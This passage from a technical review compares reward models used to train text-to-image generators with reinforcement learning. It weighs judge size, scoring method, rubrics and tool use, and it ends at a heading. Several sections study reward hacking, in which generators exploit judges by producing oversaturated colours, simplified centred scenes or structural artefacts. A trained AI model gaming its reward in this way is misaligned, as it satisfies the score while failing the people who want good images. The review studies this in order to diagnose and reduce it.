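Seedream 3.0 Lite, which has about a fifth of the full model's parameters, gives a cleaner comparison. When the judge grew from 8B to 26B, Lite's score rose from 65.5 to 67.3 and the full model's from 81.6 to 84.8. Lite had more room to improve, yet it closed only 5% of its gap to 100, compared with 17% for the full model. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger generators benefit more from larger judges. Their results support this, though only for one pair of generators.

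On GenEval, however, training with RewardDance improved the two generators almost equally, raising FLUX from 0.66 to 0.75 and Seedream from 0.69 to 0.79. GenEval covers only simple arrangements of objects, so FLUX may have reached its limit on the more complex prompts while still learning to count and to match colours to objects.

Changes to the judge other than its size can also improve the generator substantially. Wu and colleagues trained the 8B judge on explanations written by a stronger VLM, and Seedream's score rose 2 points, from 81.6 to 83.6. More than tripling the judge's size added 3.2 points. The explanations require no extra computation during RL, because the judge gives its verdict first and the program reads only that.

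How the judge produces its score mattered more for FLUX than for Seedream. An 8B judge with an added layer that outputs a single number brought FLUX to 70.8, no better than the 1B judge that outputs "yes" or "no". An 8B judge that outputs the probability of "yes" brought FLUX to 71.6 without a reference image and 73.0 with one. For Seedream, the same changes raised the score only from 80.7 to 81.6.

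### Is a high variance of scores a sign of less hacking?

Wu and colleagues also argue that large judges resist reward hacking. They tracked reward variance over a moving window of 1,000 training iterations. The variance almost disappeared late in training with the 1B and 2B judges but stayed high with the 26B judge. They take low variance as a sign that the generator has settled on uniform images with high scores, and high variance as a sign that it is still exploring.

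This is weak evidence, because the variance depends on the judge as well as the images. A stricter judge could give more varied scores to the same images, so a fair comparison would score the images from all the runs with one judge. Variance also falls when training succeeds, because if every image satisfies the prompt, every score should be high. If the window covers many prompts, the variance can stay high because some prompts are harder than others, even if the generator draws nearly the same picture every time for a given prompt.

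Human ratings at several points during each run would be a better test, because they could show whether quality peaks later with a larger judge, as Gao and colleagues found for text. The final ratings don't show this. Even with the 1B judge, Seedream ended slightly above its starting score, but the raters only checked whether images matched their prompts, so they would have missed any damage to how the images looked.

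More direct evidence comes from image editing, where a model changes an existing picture as instructed. *UniWorld-V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained an editor with judges of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The edited pictures visibly drifted from the originals with the 3B judge, and less so with the 7B judge. The variance of the scores collapsed early with both of these judges but stayed high with the 32B one. Here, low variance did accompany visible hacking, most clearly with the smallest judge.

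### PromptEcho and the probability of the prompt

RewardDance needs a large set of human preferences to train its judges. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, used an off-the-shelf VLM at Alibaba without training it at all. The program shows the VLM a generated image with the request "Describe this image in detail." It then computes how probable the VLM would find the original prompt as the description. If the prompt c consists of the tokens (words or parts of words) c₁ to c_n, the reward for image x is

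R(x, c) = (1/n) × Σ log p(c_t | c₁ … c_{t−1}, x, request).

Suppose the prompt is "two cats on grass", each word counts as one token, and the VLM gives "two" a probability of 0.5 when the image shows two cats and 0.1 when it shows five. If the probabilities of the other words stay the same, the first image scores (ln 0.5 − ln 0.1)/4, or about 0.4, higher than the second. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who developed nearly the same reward in *Read It Back*, found that when the prompt asked for two cats and the actual image showed five, mainly the probability of "Two" fell.

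Some words are easy to guess from the text alone, but this doesn't distort training. As Huang and colleagues point out, the part of the score that comes from the text alone is the same for all images of a prompt, so it drops out when the program subtracts the group's mean.

Liu and colleagues at Alibaba trained the generator Z-Image with two sizes of the same VLM, Qwen3-VL, as the judge. They then used Google's VLM Gemini 3 Flash to compare images generated from 2,000 long captions before and after training. The net win rate in the table below is the share of comparisons that the trained generator won minus the share it lost. DPG-Bench uses long prompts, and TIIFBench has a short and a long version of each prompt.

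| Measure | Before training | 8B judge | 32B judge | 32B judge, written score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net win rate, in points | – | +18.3 | +26.8 | −3.3 |
| GenEval | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| DPG-Bench | 86.9 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 86.9 |
| TIIFBench, short prompts | 84.9 | 89.1 | 88.5 | 82.4 |
| TIIFBench, long prompts | 83.2 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 84.6 |

The 32B judge did better than the 8B judge on everything except the short TIIFBench prompts. Its 8.5-point lead in net win rate is nearly three times the standard error of the difference, so the choice of test captions probably doesn't explain it. But the model that wrote the captions might. The 32B model wrote all the training captions, in response to the same request that the program later used for scoring, and the test captions came from the same source. Liu and colleagues matched captioning and scoring on purpose, because different VLMs tend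 to describe images differently. The 8B judge therefore had to score captions in another model's style. This mismatch can't explain the 32B judge's whole advantage, since it also has a clear lead on GenEval, whose short prompts look nothing like those captions. A run with captions written by the 8B model would show how much the mismatch matters.

### The same 32B model as a poor judge

The last column of the table is the most informative. The judge is the same 32B model, but here it writes a score for each image, and the program uses that score as the reward. After training on this reward, the generator lost slightly more comparisons with its untrained version than it won.

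Liu and colleagues explain that the model often wrote the same score for all eight images of a prompt, so the generator learned nothing from them. The comparisons fit this explanation, since a generator that had hardly changed would produce many ties. After training with written scores, 41% of comparisons were ties, compared with 4% after training with the prompt's probability. The loss of 3.3 points is only about two standard errors, so it may mean little more than a failure to learn.

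Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with the generator BAGEL. Training on written scores from 1 to 5 lowered its GenEval score from 0.840 to 0.777, while training on the prompt's probability raised it to 0.895. The use of a different judge may partly explain the drop. Noise in the written scores may also have contributed, because a single mistake can have a large effect. If a VLM gives fifteen images a 5 and mistakenly gives one a 4, standard GRPO assigns that image an advantage of −3.9.

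They also tried scoring images by the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. This gave 0.831 on GenEval, slightly below the starting point, so a continuous score is not sufficient by itself. RewardDance also uses the probability of "yes", but its VLMs were trained on preference pairs and usually had a reference image for comparison.

### Larger judges that did no better

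Several other experiments compare VLMs of different sizes, none specially trained, as judges. Huang and colleagues did this for BAGEL. *Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained both a generator and an editor, while *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an editor, as Li and colleagues had. GEdit-Bench, in the table below, is an image-editing test in which a VLM rates the results.

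| Experiment | Trained model | Test | Before training | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | BAGEL | GenEval | 0.840 | 0.878 (8B) | 0.883 (30B), 0.868 (235B) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.52 | 0.76 (8B) | 0.70 (32B) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen-Image-Edit | GEdit-Bench | 7.54 | 7.69 (8B) | 7.65 (32B) |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen-Image-Edit | GEdit-Bench | 7.54 | 7.66 (7B) | 7.74 (32B) |
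| Luo and colleagues | OmniGen2 | GEdit-Bench | 6.28 | 6.22 (7B) | 6.42 (72B) |

Most of these differences are small, and none is as clear as the rise for Seedream. With BAGEL, the 235B judge did worse than the 8B judge on GenEval and on both versions of TIIFBench. Huang and colleagues suspect that the extra capacity of the largest models goes into reasoning, while the ability to match an image to a caption stops improving at a moderate size.

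"Size" is also ambiguous here, because the 30B and 235B models use only part of their network for each token, about 3 billion and 22 billion parameters. Results on all three tests get worse with each increase in the judge's parameters in use, from 3B to 8B to 22B. The differences are about a point or less, so they may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that larger judges are better.

BAGEL, which can read images as well as generate them, got its best GenEval score, 0.895, with itself as the judge, even though the 235B judge is about 30 times larger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the image encoder and pretraining data that BAGEL's reading and generating halves share, which may help it read its own images better. They found a similar advantage for OmniGen2, another model of this kind, whose average over four tests was about one point higher with its own 3B reader as the judge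 than with the 30B judge.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each judge's scores were from human scores on a scale of 1 to 5. For editing, the 32B model was no more accurate than the 8B model (its average error was 0.90, against 0.87), which helps to explain why it did not train a better editor. For generation, the 32B model was more accurate (0.54 against 0.63). Even so, the generator trained with it did better than the one trained with the 8B model on two of five measures and worse on the other three, including GenEval.

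Training conditions can matter far more than any of these differences. Zhao and colleagues also tried the scoring method of Li and colleagues with a 32B judge on the same editor. The editor's GEdit-Bench score fell from 7.54 to 4.06, whereas Li and colleagues had reported a rise to 7.74. The two groups used different training data and settings, and either could explain the discrepancy. A comparison of judge sizes under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

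Many developers measure only how size affects the judge's own accuracy. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) reports that accuracy rises smoothly with size. *DiT-Reward* (2026), which turns an image generator into a judge, reports consistent gains when that generator is larger. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026), accuracy at judging positions rose from 89.1% at 3B to 95.8% at 7B and 97.3% at 32B. The developers used the 7B judge for all their RL because the 32B judge's small gain in accuracy did not seem worth the slower training. The results for Stable Diffusion and BAGEL suggest that such gains may not carry over to the generator.

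### What changes along with the parameter count

A larger judge usually differs from a smaller one in accuracy and in how finely it scores, and often in what it learned during training. Experiments that keep the size fixed suggest that each of these differences can matter as much as size.

Training data made a large difference for editing. Luo and colleagues trained a 7B judge on scores from GPT-4.1. Averaging four scores per image, it raised OmniGen2 to 6.68, compared with 6.42 for an untrained 72B judge. Zhao and colleagues trained 8B judges that beat the untrained 8B and 32B models on every overall test of both generation and editing. The scores used to train their generation judge came from a 235B model that worked through a checklist for each prompt, so the small judge probably gained some of the larger model's ability. More training isn't always better. The base version of a 12B Gemma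 model brought BAGEL to 0.887 on GenEval, while the instruction-tuned version brought it to 0.875.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how fine-grained its scores are. Li and colleagues found that when a VLM wrote a score from 0 to 5, it agreed with human choices on 61% of pairs. When they instead averaged the six possible scores, weighted by the probability the VLM gave each one, agreement rose to 75%. That is a bigger gain than RewardDance's judges made between 1B and 26B parameters, although the tests are different.

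Ties probably explain part of this, as results from Luo and colleagues suggest. They count a judge as right only if it scores the better image strictly higher, so a tie is an error. An untrained 7B judge was right on just 33% of pairs when assessing whether an edit had preserved the rest of the picture, while guessing with no ties would give 50%. Averaging four scores, which reduces both ties and noise, raised the overall accuracy of their trained 7B judge from 66% to 73%, above the 70% their 72B judge reached with a single score.

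Luo and colleagues also trained two 7B judges on the same images, one with scores from GPT-4.1 and the other with scores from GPT-5. The two were almost equally accurate (63.7% and 63.8%), but the judge trained on GPT-4.1's scores gave more widely spread scores and produced a slightly better editor, as rated by both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They attribute the better editor to the wider spread, citing Razin and colleagues. That argument is less convincing here because their training algorithm, Flow-GRPO, divides each group's scores by their spread. The wider spread may have helped only because it meant fewer ties, and the editors differ by less than 0.1 on GEdit-Bench.

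A larger judge may improve training even when a more accurate one doesn't. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write fiction and other creative texts with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges brought substantial gains, even when they were larger than the model being trained. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than judges that answered directly, but they trained worse writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. A fixed 32B model rated the writing, and a limited check with a different rater was inconclusive.

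To separate these factors for images, developers could degrade the 26B RewardDance judge and train Seedream again. They could round the judge's probabilities to five levels, or add errors until it is only as accurate as the 8B judge. If rounding removed most of the large judge's advantage, a finer score from the 8B judge might recover much of it with less compute.

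## Experiments that change the kind of judge

Judges of similar size can differ in which errors they detect and how they turn those errors into a score. In *Getting Space Right*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with five judges and measured how well the results followed prompts about the arrangement of objects. Training with one judge made the generator far worse. Among the better judges, a large difference in accuracy had only a small effect on the trained generator.

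### SpatialCritic, a judge with tools

SpatialCritic is the most accurate of the five. Tan and colleagues built it by connecting the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B to specialised vision programs that locate and count objects, trace their outlines, estimate their depth and determine which way they face. To compare two images, the VLM splits the prompt into separate claims and marks the uncertain ones. It then chooses tools for those claims and uses their measurements to pick the better image.

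If a prompt asks for a palm tree in front of a blue beach umbrella, the claims are that both objects are present, the umbrella is blue and the tree is nearer. Depth comparisons are common, so SpatialCritic handles them with a fixed routine that outlines both objects and compares their depths. For a less common prompt, such as one with two of three dogs facing a fountain, it plans its own series of tool calls.

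Training this judge required image pairs with a known right answer. A language model wrote prompts and altered versions that each violated one condition of the original, and image generators made an image for each. A 235B VLM and then human inspectors checked that one image matched the original prompt and the other violated it in the intended way. SpatialCritic was trained on 4,389 such pairs using RL, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one and −1.5 for an unusable one. Correct but long-winded answers received a slightly smaller reward.

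The table shows how often several judges chose the right image on SpaRW-Eval, a test of 5,572 pairs that Tan and colleagues built in the same way.

| Judge | All pairs | Depth | 2D position | 3D pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no tools | 84.9% | 58.3% | 48.1% | 91.0% |
| SpatialScore (7B) | 87.5% | 76.9% | 86.1% | 61.7% |
| SpatialCritic before its RL | 92.9% | 88.0% | 79.7% | 92.6% |
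| Qwen3-VL-235B, no tools | 93.3% | 68.5% | 67.1% | 95.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (320B) | 94.5% | 87.0% | 74.7% | 97.0% |
| SpatialCritic | 95.1% | 90.7% | 81.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (proprietary) | 96.7% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 97.4% |

Most of the improvement over the plain 8B model came from the tools, which added 8.0 points before any training, while RL added another 2.2. With the tools, a small model slightly outperforms one 40 times its size.

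SpatialCritic has an advantage on this test because the same process produced its training pairs and the test pairs. SpatialScore, the 7B judge of positions from *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, did much better on its own developers' test. The overall figure is also a weaker measure of spatial relations than its name suggests, because the scores by category imply that about 70% of the pairs only test whether objects are present and have the right attributes. About 14% more test 3D pose, and SpatialScore's weakness there accounts for about two thirds of its gap to SpatialCritic.

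### What each judge did to the generator

Tan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and BAGEL, averaged seven scores from three benchmarks, and used Qwen3-VL-235B as the outside check. DiffusionNFT and AWM are alternatives to the Flow-GRPO algorithm. GenEval-2 is a newer benchmark with prepared questions about each image. SpatialReward uses detectors, as SpatialCritic does, but follows a fixed procedure for each type of prompt.

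| Judge | Algorithm | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 51.9 | 77.5 |
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 59.1 | 82.0 |
| GenEval | AWM | 65.4 | – |
| SpatialReward | Flow-GRPO | 77.4 | – |
| SpatialScore | Flow-GRPO | 80.8 | – |
| GenEval-2 | Flow-GRPO | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| GenEval-2 | DiffusionNFT | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| SpatialCritic | Flow-GRPO | 81.9 | 83.7 |
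| SpatialCritic, prompts from simple to complex | Flow-GRPO | 83.9 | 86.5 |

A narrow judge can do more harm than good. Stable Diffusion lost 13 to 27 points, depending on the algorithm, when trained on GenEval's detector, and with Flow-GRPO its ImageReward score fell from 0.74 to −1.32. Tan and colleagues blame rules that fail when one object partly hides another, and training prompts that require complex scenes from the start.

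When a judge scores only a small part of the image, training can damage the rest, but whether it does depends on the training settings. In the original Flow-GRPO experiments, training the same generator on GenEval with a KL penalty raised its ImageReward score. Bhatnagar found that a GenEval-trained generator did well even on objects the detector can't recognise, and BAGEL lost only 1.2 points with DiffusionNFT.

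Among the judges that helped, accuracy mattered little. SpatialCritic is 7.6 points more accurate than SpatialScore, yet the generator trained with it is only 1.1 points better. Changing the prompts and their order added 2.0 points for Stable Diffusion and 2.8 for BAGEL. Changing the algorithm also helped about as much as changing the judge, since GenEval-2 with DiffusionNFT slightly outperformed SpatialCritic with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion.

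Huang and colleagues found something similar for BAGEL. Switching the algorithm from AlphaGRPO to AWM raised its GenEval score from 0.850 to 0.880 when the judge broke the prompt into questions. Keeping AWM and making BAGEL its own judge raised the score only from 0.880 to 0.895.

The program orders prompts using a map of 13 skills and their prerequisites. Layout, for example, requires counting, position and topology (such as whether one thing is inside another), while occlusion requires topology and depth. The program introduces a skill once the generator has mastered its prerequisites, which normally means a running average score of at least 0.60 over at least 200 images. It also returns to skills that have slipped. This ordering probably helps because the images for a prompt far beyond the generator's ability all fail, which gives GRPO little to learn from. The judge still matters because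 its scores determine when a skill counts as mastered.

### Why the extra accuracy brought so little

Almost all of SpatialCritic's 1.1-point lead over SpatialScore comes from one of the seven scores, 3D relations in the benchmark UniGenBench++. The generator trained with SpatialCritic scored 85.3 on it, and the one trained with SpatialScore scored 78.7. None of the other six scores differed by more than 1.2 points. SpatialCritic's largest advantage as a judge is also in 3D, where it is 34 points more accurate on pose and 14 on depth. A judge's extra accuracy on one skill may therefore improve that skill in the generator but barely change an average over many skills. Since UniGenBench++ has only 600 prompts for ten dimensions, chance may have enlarged the 3D difference.

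The training prompts also differ between some rows. SpatialCritic without the special ordering used the GenEval-2 prompts, while some other judges used GenEval's. The ordered run used its own prompts, so its extra points come from the new prompts and their order together. However, Tan and colleagues report a separate experiment that supports the ordering.

The fairest comparison in the table is between GenEval-2 and SpatialCritic under Flow-GRPO, because both runs use the same prompts and algorithm. SpatialCritic leads by 0.7 points for Stable Diffusion and by 3.2 for BAGEL, whose score dropped after training with GenEval-2. The two rewards also affected appearance differently, which the average doesn't show. Stable Diffusion's ImageReward score fell from 0.74 to 0.24 with GenEval-2 and rose to 0.86 with SpatialCritic.

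The outside check could bias these results in either direction. It comes from the same model family as SpatialCritic, and a 235B Qwen model filtered SpatialCritic's training pairs, so the check may share SpatialCritic's errors and overstate its gains. But the check is much less accurate than SpatialCritic on depth and 2D position, as the accuracy table shows, so it may miss real improvements there. Human ratings of the trained generators would help settle this.

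### Seven rewards under the same training conditions

In *RubricRL*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison, changing only the reward while keeping the training method and settings fixed for each generator. Two of their four generators, built on the language models Phi3 and Qwen2.5, generate an image as a sequence of tokens. The other two are Qwen-Image and FLUX.1 Dev.

Their own judge uses a rubric, a checklist written for each prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini proposes criteria, such as the right number of objects or correct lettering, and selects the ten most important. It then answers yes or no for each, and the reward is the share of criteria the image meets. Among the alternatives, CLIPScore measures the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the prompt, and LLaVA-Reward is a judge trained on human preferences. AR-GRPO and X-Omni each combine several scores with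 fixed weights. The table gives GenEval scores, which none of the seven rewards used directly.

| Reward | Phi3 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen-Image | FLUX.1 Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| CLIPScore | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| HPSv2 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-Reward | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| AR-GRPO mixture | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
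| X-Omni mixture | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Rubric | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The rubric judge did best with every generator, and by a wide margin with the two strongest. HPSv2 made both of those generators worse. The choice of judge mattered more here than in most of the comparisons by size, where results often differed by a point or two.

However, GenEval is itself a checklist, so it favours a judge that uses one. On the long prompts of DPG-Bench, training with HPSv2 raised Qwen-Image's score from 82.4 to 85.3, and the rubric judge's 86.2 was barely above UnifiedReward's 86.0. Training with HPSv2 therefore made Qwen-Image better at following long descriptions but worse at counting and placing objects. But human raters who saw images from all the trained models for 100 prompts chose the rubric-trained model's most often, so its advantage isn't only an artefact of GenEval.

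The experiment doesn't show how much of this advantage comes from the checklist, because o4-mini is also a far more capable model than CLIP or the networks behind the other judges. A run in which o4-mini gives each image a single overall score would separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of the more capable model.

Feng and colleagues found that the rubric judge's verdicts matched those of people 94.8% of the time, but that it miscounted overlapping zebras and intertwined bicycles, especially in poorly drawn images. Training with it improved counting only in the better generators. The counting score rose from 0.46 to 0.61 with Phi3 and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Qwen-Image, but stayed at 0.25 with Qwen2.5, the weakest generator.

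### Other ways to build a judge

*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a rubric, but only on the judge's accuracy. It compares two versions of a 9B VLM trained on the same image pairs. One learned only which image people preferred, while the other learned to write weighted criteria, score each image from 0 to 4 on every criterion and add up the results. On the MMRB2 benchmark, the rubric version chose the preferred image 70.3% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the other. Further training raised the rubric version's accuracy to 72.0%, compared with 66.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B without fine-tuning. The paper does not train an image generator with the rubric judge, so whether the judge's higher accuracy would lead to a better generator is still unknown.

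*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to give fine-grained scores without reasoning about every image. A 27B judge first reasons about an image, then assigns a probability to each possible score. The reward is the average of the scores weighted by these probabilities, as in Li and colleagues' editing experiments. A 9B judge then learns to predict the same probabilities without reasoning first. It ranks 88.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 89.6% for the 27B judge, and produces one token instead of about 750.

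Professional raters compared images for 400 prompts from before and after training with this 9B judge. The share who preferred the trained generator was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share who preferred the original. This is a large gain in human preference, but Jin and colleagues trained the generator with only this judge, so we can't attribute the gain to the score probabilities in particular.

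The idea of correcting a judge by its own confidence is older. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, scored each image against its prompt x₀ and against similar but wrong prompts x₁ to x_m. With r(x, y) as the original judge's score for image y and prompt x, the new reward is

exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) / [exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) + Σ exp(r(x_j, y)/τ)],

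where τ controls how sharply it distinguishes the scores. Suppose τ is 1 and an image scores 2 for "two dogs", 1 for "three dogs" and 0 for "three cats". The reward is then 0.67. If the image were prettier and each score rose by one point, the reward would still be 0.67. The formula therefore removes any bonus for good looks that doesn't depend on the prompt, which is a known weakness of judges trained on preferences.

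The correction helped most with counting. Kim and colleagues had people label images as right or wrong, then measured how often each judge scored a right image above a wrong one. On prompts about numbers of objects, PickScore did so 73% of the time and the corrected judge, which also used ImageReward, 81%. The effect depended on the choice of wrong prompts. Averaged over all their prompts, random wrong prompts lowered PickScore's figure from 76% to 64%, while ones written by a language model raised it to 78%, and adding ImageReward raised it to 82%. When people compared images for fit to the prompt, generators trained with the corrected reward won twice as many comparisons as those trained with the original judges.

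Combining judges does not always help this much. The two fixed mixtures in Feng and colleagues' table did no better than CLIPScore alone. A mixture can still prevent one-sided training. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), *Janus-Pro*, a model that generates images as tokens, learned mainly what the judge measured when it was trained with a single judge. Training with an object detector as the judge raised other scores that depend on recognising objects, but lowered scores for other aspects of quality.

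Training one generator on several aims lowers its score on each only slightly, according to *PromptRL* (2026). A generator trained jointly on GenEval, lettering and PickScore scored 0.93, 0.96 and 23.94, compared with 0.97, 0.98 and 24.05 for three generators that each trained on one. These scores come from the same judges used in training, so they measure how much the aims conflict, not how good the images are.

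The judge and the generator can also start from the same model, as they do in *DiT-Reward*, which uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large for both. The judge scores the generator's compressed internal version of the image, so the finished picture doesn't have to be produced first. BAGEL's good results when it judged its own images suggest that a shared origin may help in other ways too, but testing this would require a comparison with an equally accurate judge from an unrelated model.

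### Which measure of a judge predicts the trained generator?

Developers usually compare judges by their accuracy on a benchmark of image pairs, but the ranking depends on the benchmark. Kan and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B was more accurate than HPSv3 on MMRB2, at 72.7% to 60.2%. HPSv3 was more accurate on GenAI-Bench-Verified, a set of pairs whose labels three experts had confirmed, at 81.0% to 77.0%.

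A more accurate reward model does not reliably train a better image generator. On SpaRW-Eval, CLIP is right on 75.3% of pairs, HPSv2 on 83.1% and UnifiedReward on 85.7%. Yet of the three, CLIPScore gave both Qwen-Image and FLUX their highest GenEval scores after training, though also their lowest DPG-Bench scores. One possible reason for the GenEval result is that CLIP learned to match images to captions, not to favour attractive pictures. That could make it less accurate at predicting preferences but also less likely to reward a beautiful image with the wrong number of objects.

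Even a picker's usefulness is hard to predict from its accuracy. When Tan and colleagues used judges to choose among Stable Diffusion's images, SpatialCritic raised the score on a spatial benchmark from 70.8 to 74.4. GLM-5.3-Flash, which is only 0.6 points less accurate on SpaRW-Eval, raised it to 71.8. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that benchmark accuracy also did not predict the gain from best-of-N when judges picked image captions and answers to questions. Two of its judges had almost the same overall accuracy, 59.7% and 60.3%, but one was 6.4 points better at detecting invented details and the other was 6.6 points better on reasoning.

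Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer an explanation for why accuracy is a poor guide. It treats every wrong ranking as equally bad, but some errors hardly affect training and some even help. In the simplest version of their model, the push that training gives to each output is

probability of the output × (its score − the current average score).

Suppose a generator that should draw four giraffes draws four in 2% of its images, five in 48% and none in the rest. Under Flow-GRPO's partial-credit rule, these images score 1, 0.75 and 0, for an average of 0.38. The push towards each result is its share of the images multiplied by how far its score is above the average. This is 0.48 × 0.37, about 0.18, for five giraffes and 0.02 × 0.62, about 0.012, for four, so the generator first becomes better at drawing five. A judge that wrongly gave five giraffes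 a score of 0 would lower the average to 0.02, and training would favour only the images with four.

Shang and colleagues proved that mediocre outputs can hold up training arbitrarily long in this way. Wrong scores for outputs the generator almost never produces have little effect, as do most errors that leave a bad output's score below the average. The researchers therefore designed versions of accuracy that account for how much harm each error does. In experiments with three families of language models, these measures usually predicted the trained model's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

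The spread of a judge's scores doesn't reliably identify a good judge either. Sun and colleagues warned that some judges, including CLIP and HPSv2.1, give closely bunched scores, so a narrow spread can't easily explain why CLIPScore and HPSv2 had such different effects on GenEval. In *Think Before You Score* (2026), the scores of a judge that reasons before answering still varied within groups late in BAGEL's training, but that variation is as weak a sign of a good judge as it was in the RewardDance experiments.

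A judge can also get better at ranking images while its scores match human scores less closely. When Jin and colleagues trained a 9B judge with RewardDance's method instead of ordinary fine-tuning, its ranking accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.2%, but the rank correlation between its scores and people's fell from 0.49 to 0.43. For GRPO, the ranking within each prompt matters more than this correlation.

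The most promising measure is probably the judge's accuracy on images the generator draws for the training prompts, broken down by skill and weighted by how often each error occurs. This measure would have shown that o4-mini could not teach counting to Qwen2.5, while the overall agreement of 94.8% did not. There is still little direct evidence for image generators. *MJ-Bench* (2024) had people rate versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with six different judges, but six are too few to choose among this many measures. A better test would be to train one generator with several dozen judges, compute every measure on the generator's own images before and during training, and have people rate the results.

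## Training runs in which the score rises and the images get worse

Most of the comparisons so far rated a generator only once, at the end of training. Scores and images collected during training show how a generator goes wrong and which reward model is responsible. They also help distinguish remedies that let the generator keep improving from those that only stop it before its images get worse.

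### Different judges, different faults

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards: HPS, a preference scorer; Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for the objects named in a text; ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image fits its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

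With HPS, colours became oversaturated and objects matched the prompt less often. The scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. With Grounding DINO or ORM, the generator drew simpler scenes with the object in the middle, which probably makes the object easier to recognise. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier gains, but the colours stayed oversaturated.

*E-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports the same fault in a larger generator. Training FLUX.1 Dev with HPSv2.1 as the only reward raised its HPS score from 0.311 to 0.391 but lowered its CLIP score, a measure of fit to the prompt, from 0.388 to 0.355. The paper also lists results for five other training algorithms with the same reward. Algorithms that reached higher HPS scores ended with lower CLIP scores, apart from one tie, so more effective algorithms seem to exploit the reward model more. The score from ImageReward,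 a second preference model, rose with all six algorithms, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

When Zhang and colleagues rewarded HPS and CLIP scores together, HPS still reached 0.382 and CLIP rose to 0.401. Even so, the generator sometimes added human faces or humanoid shapes when asked for a jellyfish asleep in a space station pod, or for alien plants in front of mythical mountains. Zhang and colleagues blame biases in the reward models. Perhaps people often preferred portraits in the data used to train those models, but nobody has tested this.

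He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two rule-based scorers, a text reader and GenEval's detector, and the images got worse in ways that neither scorer measures.

| Judge | Generator | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Janus-Pro, FLUX.1 Dev | Oversaturated colours, poorer fit to the prompt |
| HPS with CLIP | FLUX.1 Dev | Unrequested faces and human shapes |
| Grounding DINO or ORM | Janus-Pro | Simple scenes, centred objects, less variety |
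| Text reader or GenEval | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Noise, blurred backgrounds, visible artefacts |

### Faults that none of the judges penalised

Training with each of Hong and colleagues' four rewards also produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with such a fault, both for the same prompt. A judge's score was one point for each pair in which it rated the clean image higher and half a point for each tie, so guessing would give 50%.

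HPS scored 53% and ImageReward, the best of the eight existing judges, 68%. The LAION aesthetic predictor scored only 42%, because it gave the faulty image the higher score in 118 of the 202 pairs. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs and ORM in 149. These two judges usually give a bent racket the same score as a normal one, as long as it is recognisably a racket.

Among images with equal scores, training an ideal generator would not change the proportions of clean and faulty ones. In a real generator, a change that makes rackets easier to detect can also bend them, and because these reward models barely penalize the bending, training does little to correct it.

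The damage depended on how good the generator was initially. Hong and colleagues trained two sizes of Janus-Pro and had GPT-4o rate the realism of their images on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", require general knowledge.

| Reward | Realism, 1B generator | Realism, 7B generator |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.47 |
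| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The small generator became more realistic with every reward, despite the visible artefacts, but the large one became less realistic with HPS and with Grounding DINO. A reward that improves a weak generator may therefore harm a stronger one, which matters for developers who keep the same reward for successive models.

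### How a fixed judge becomes outdated

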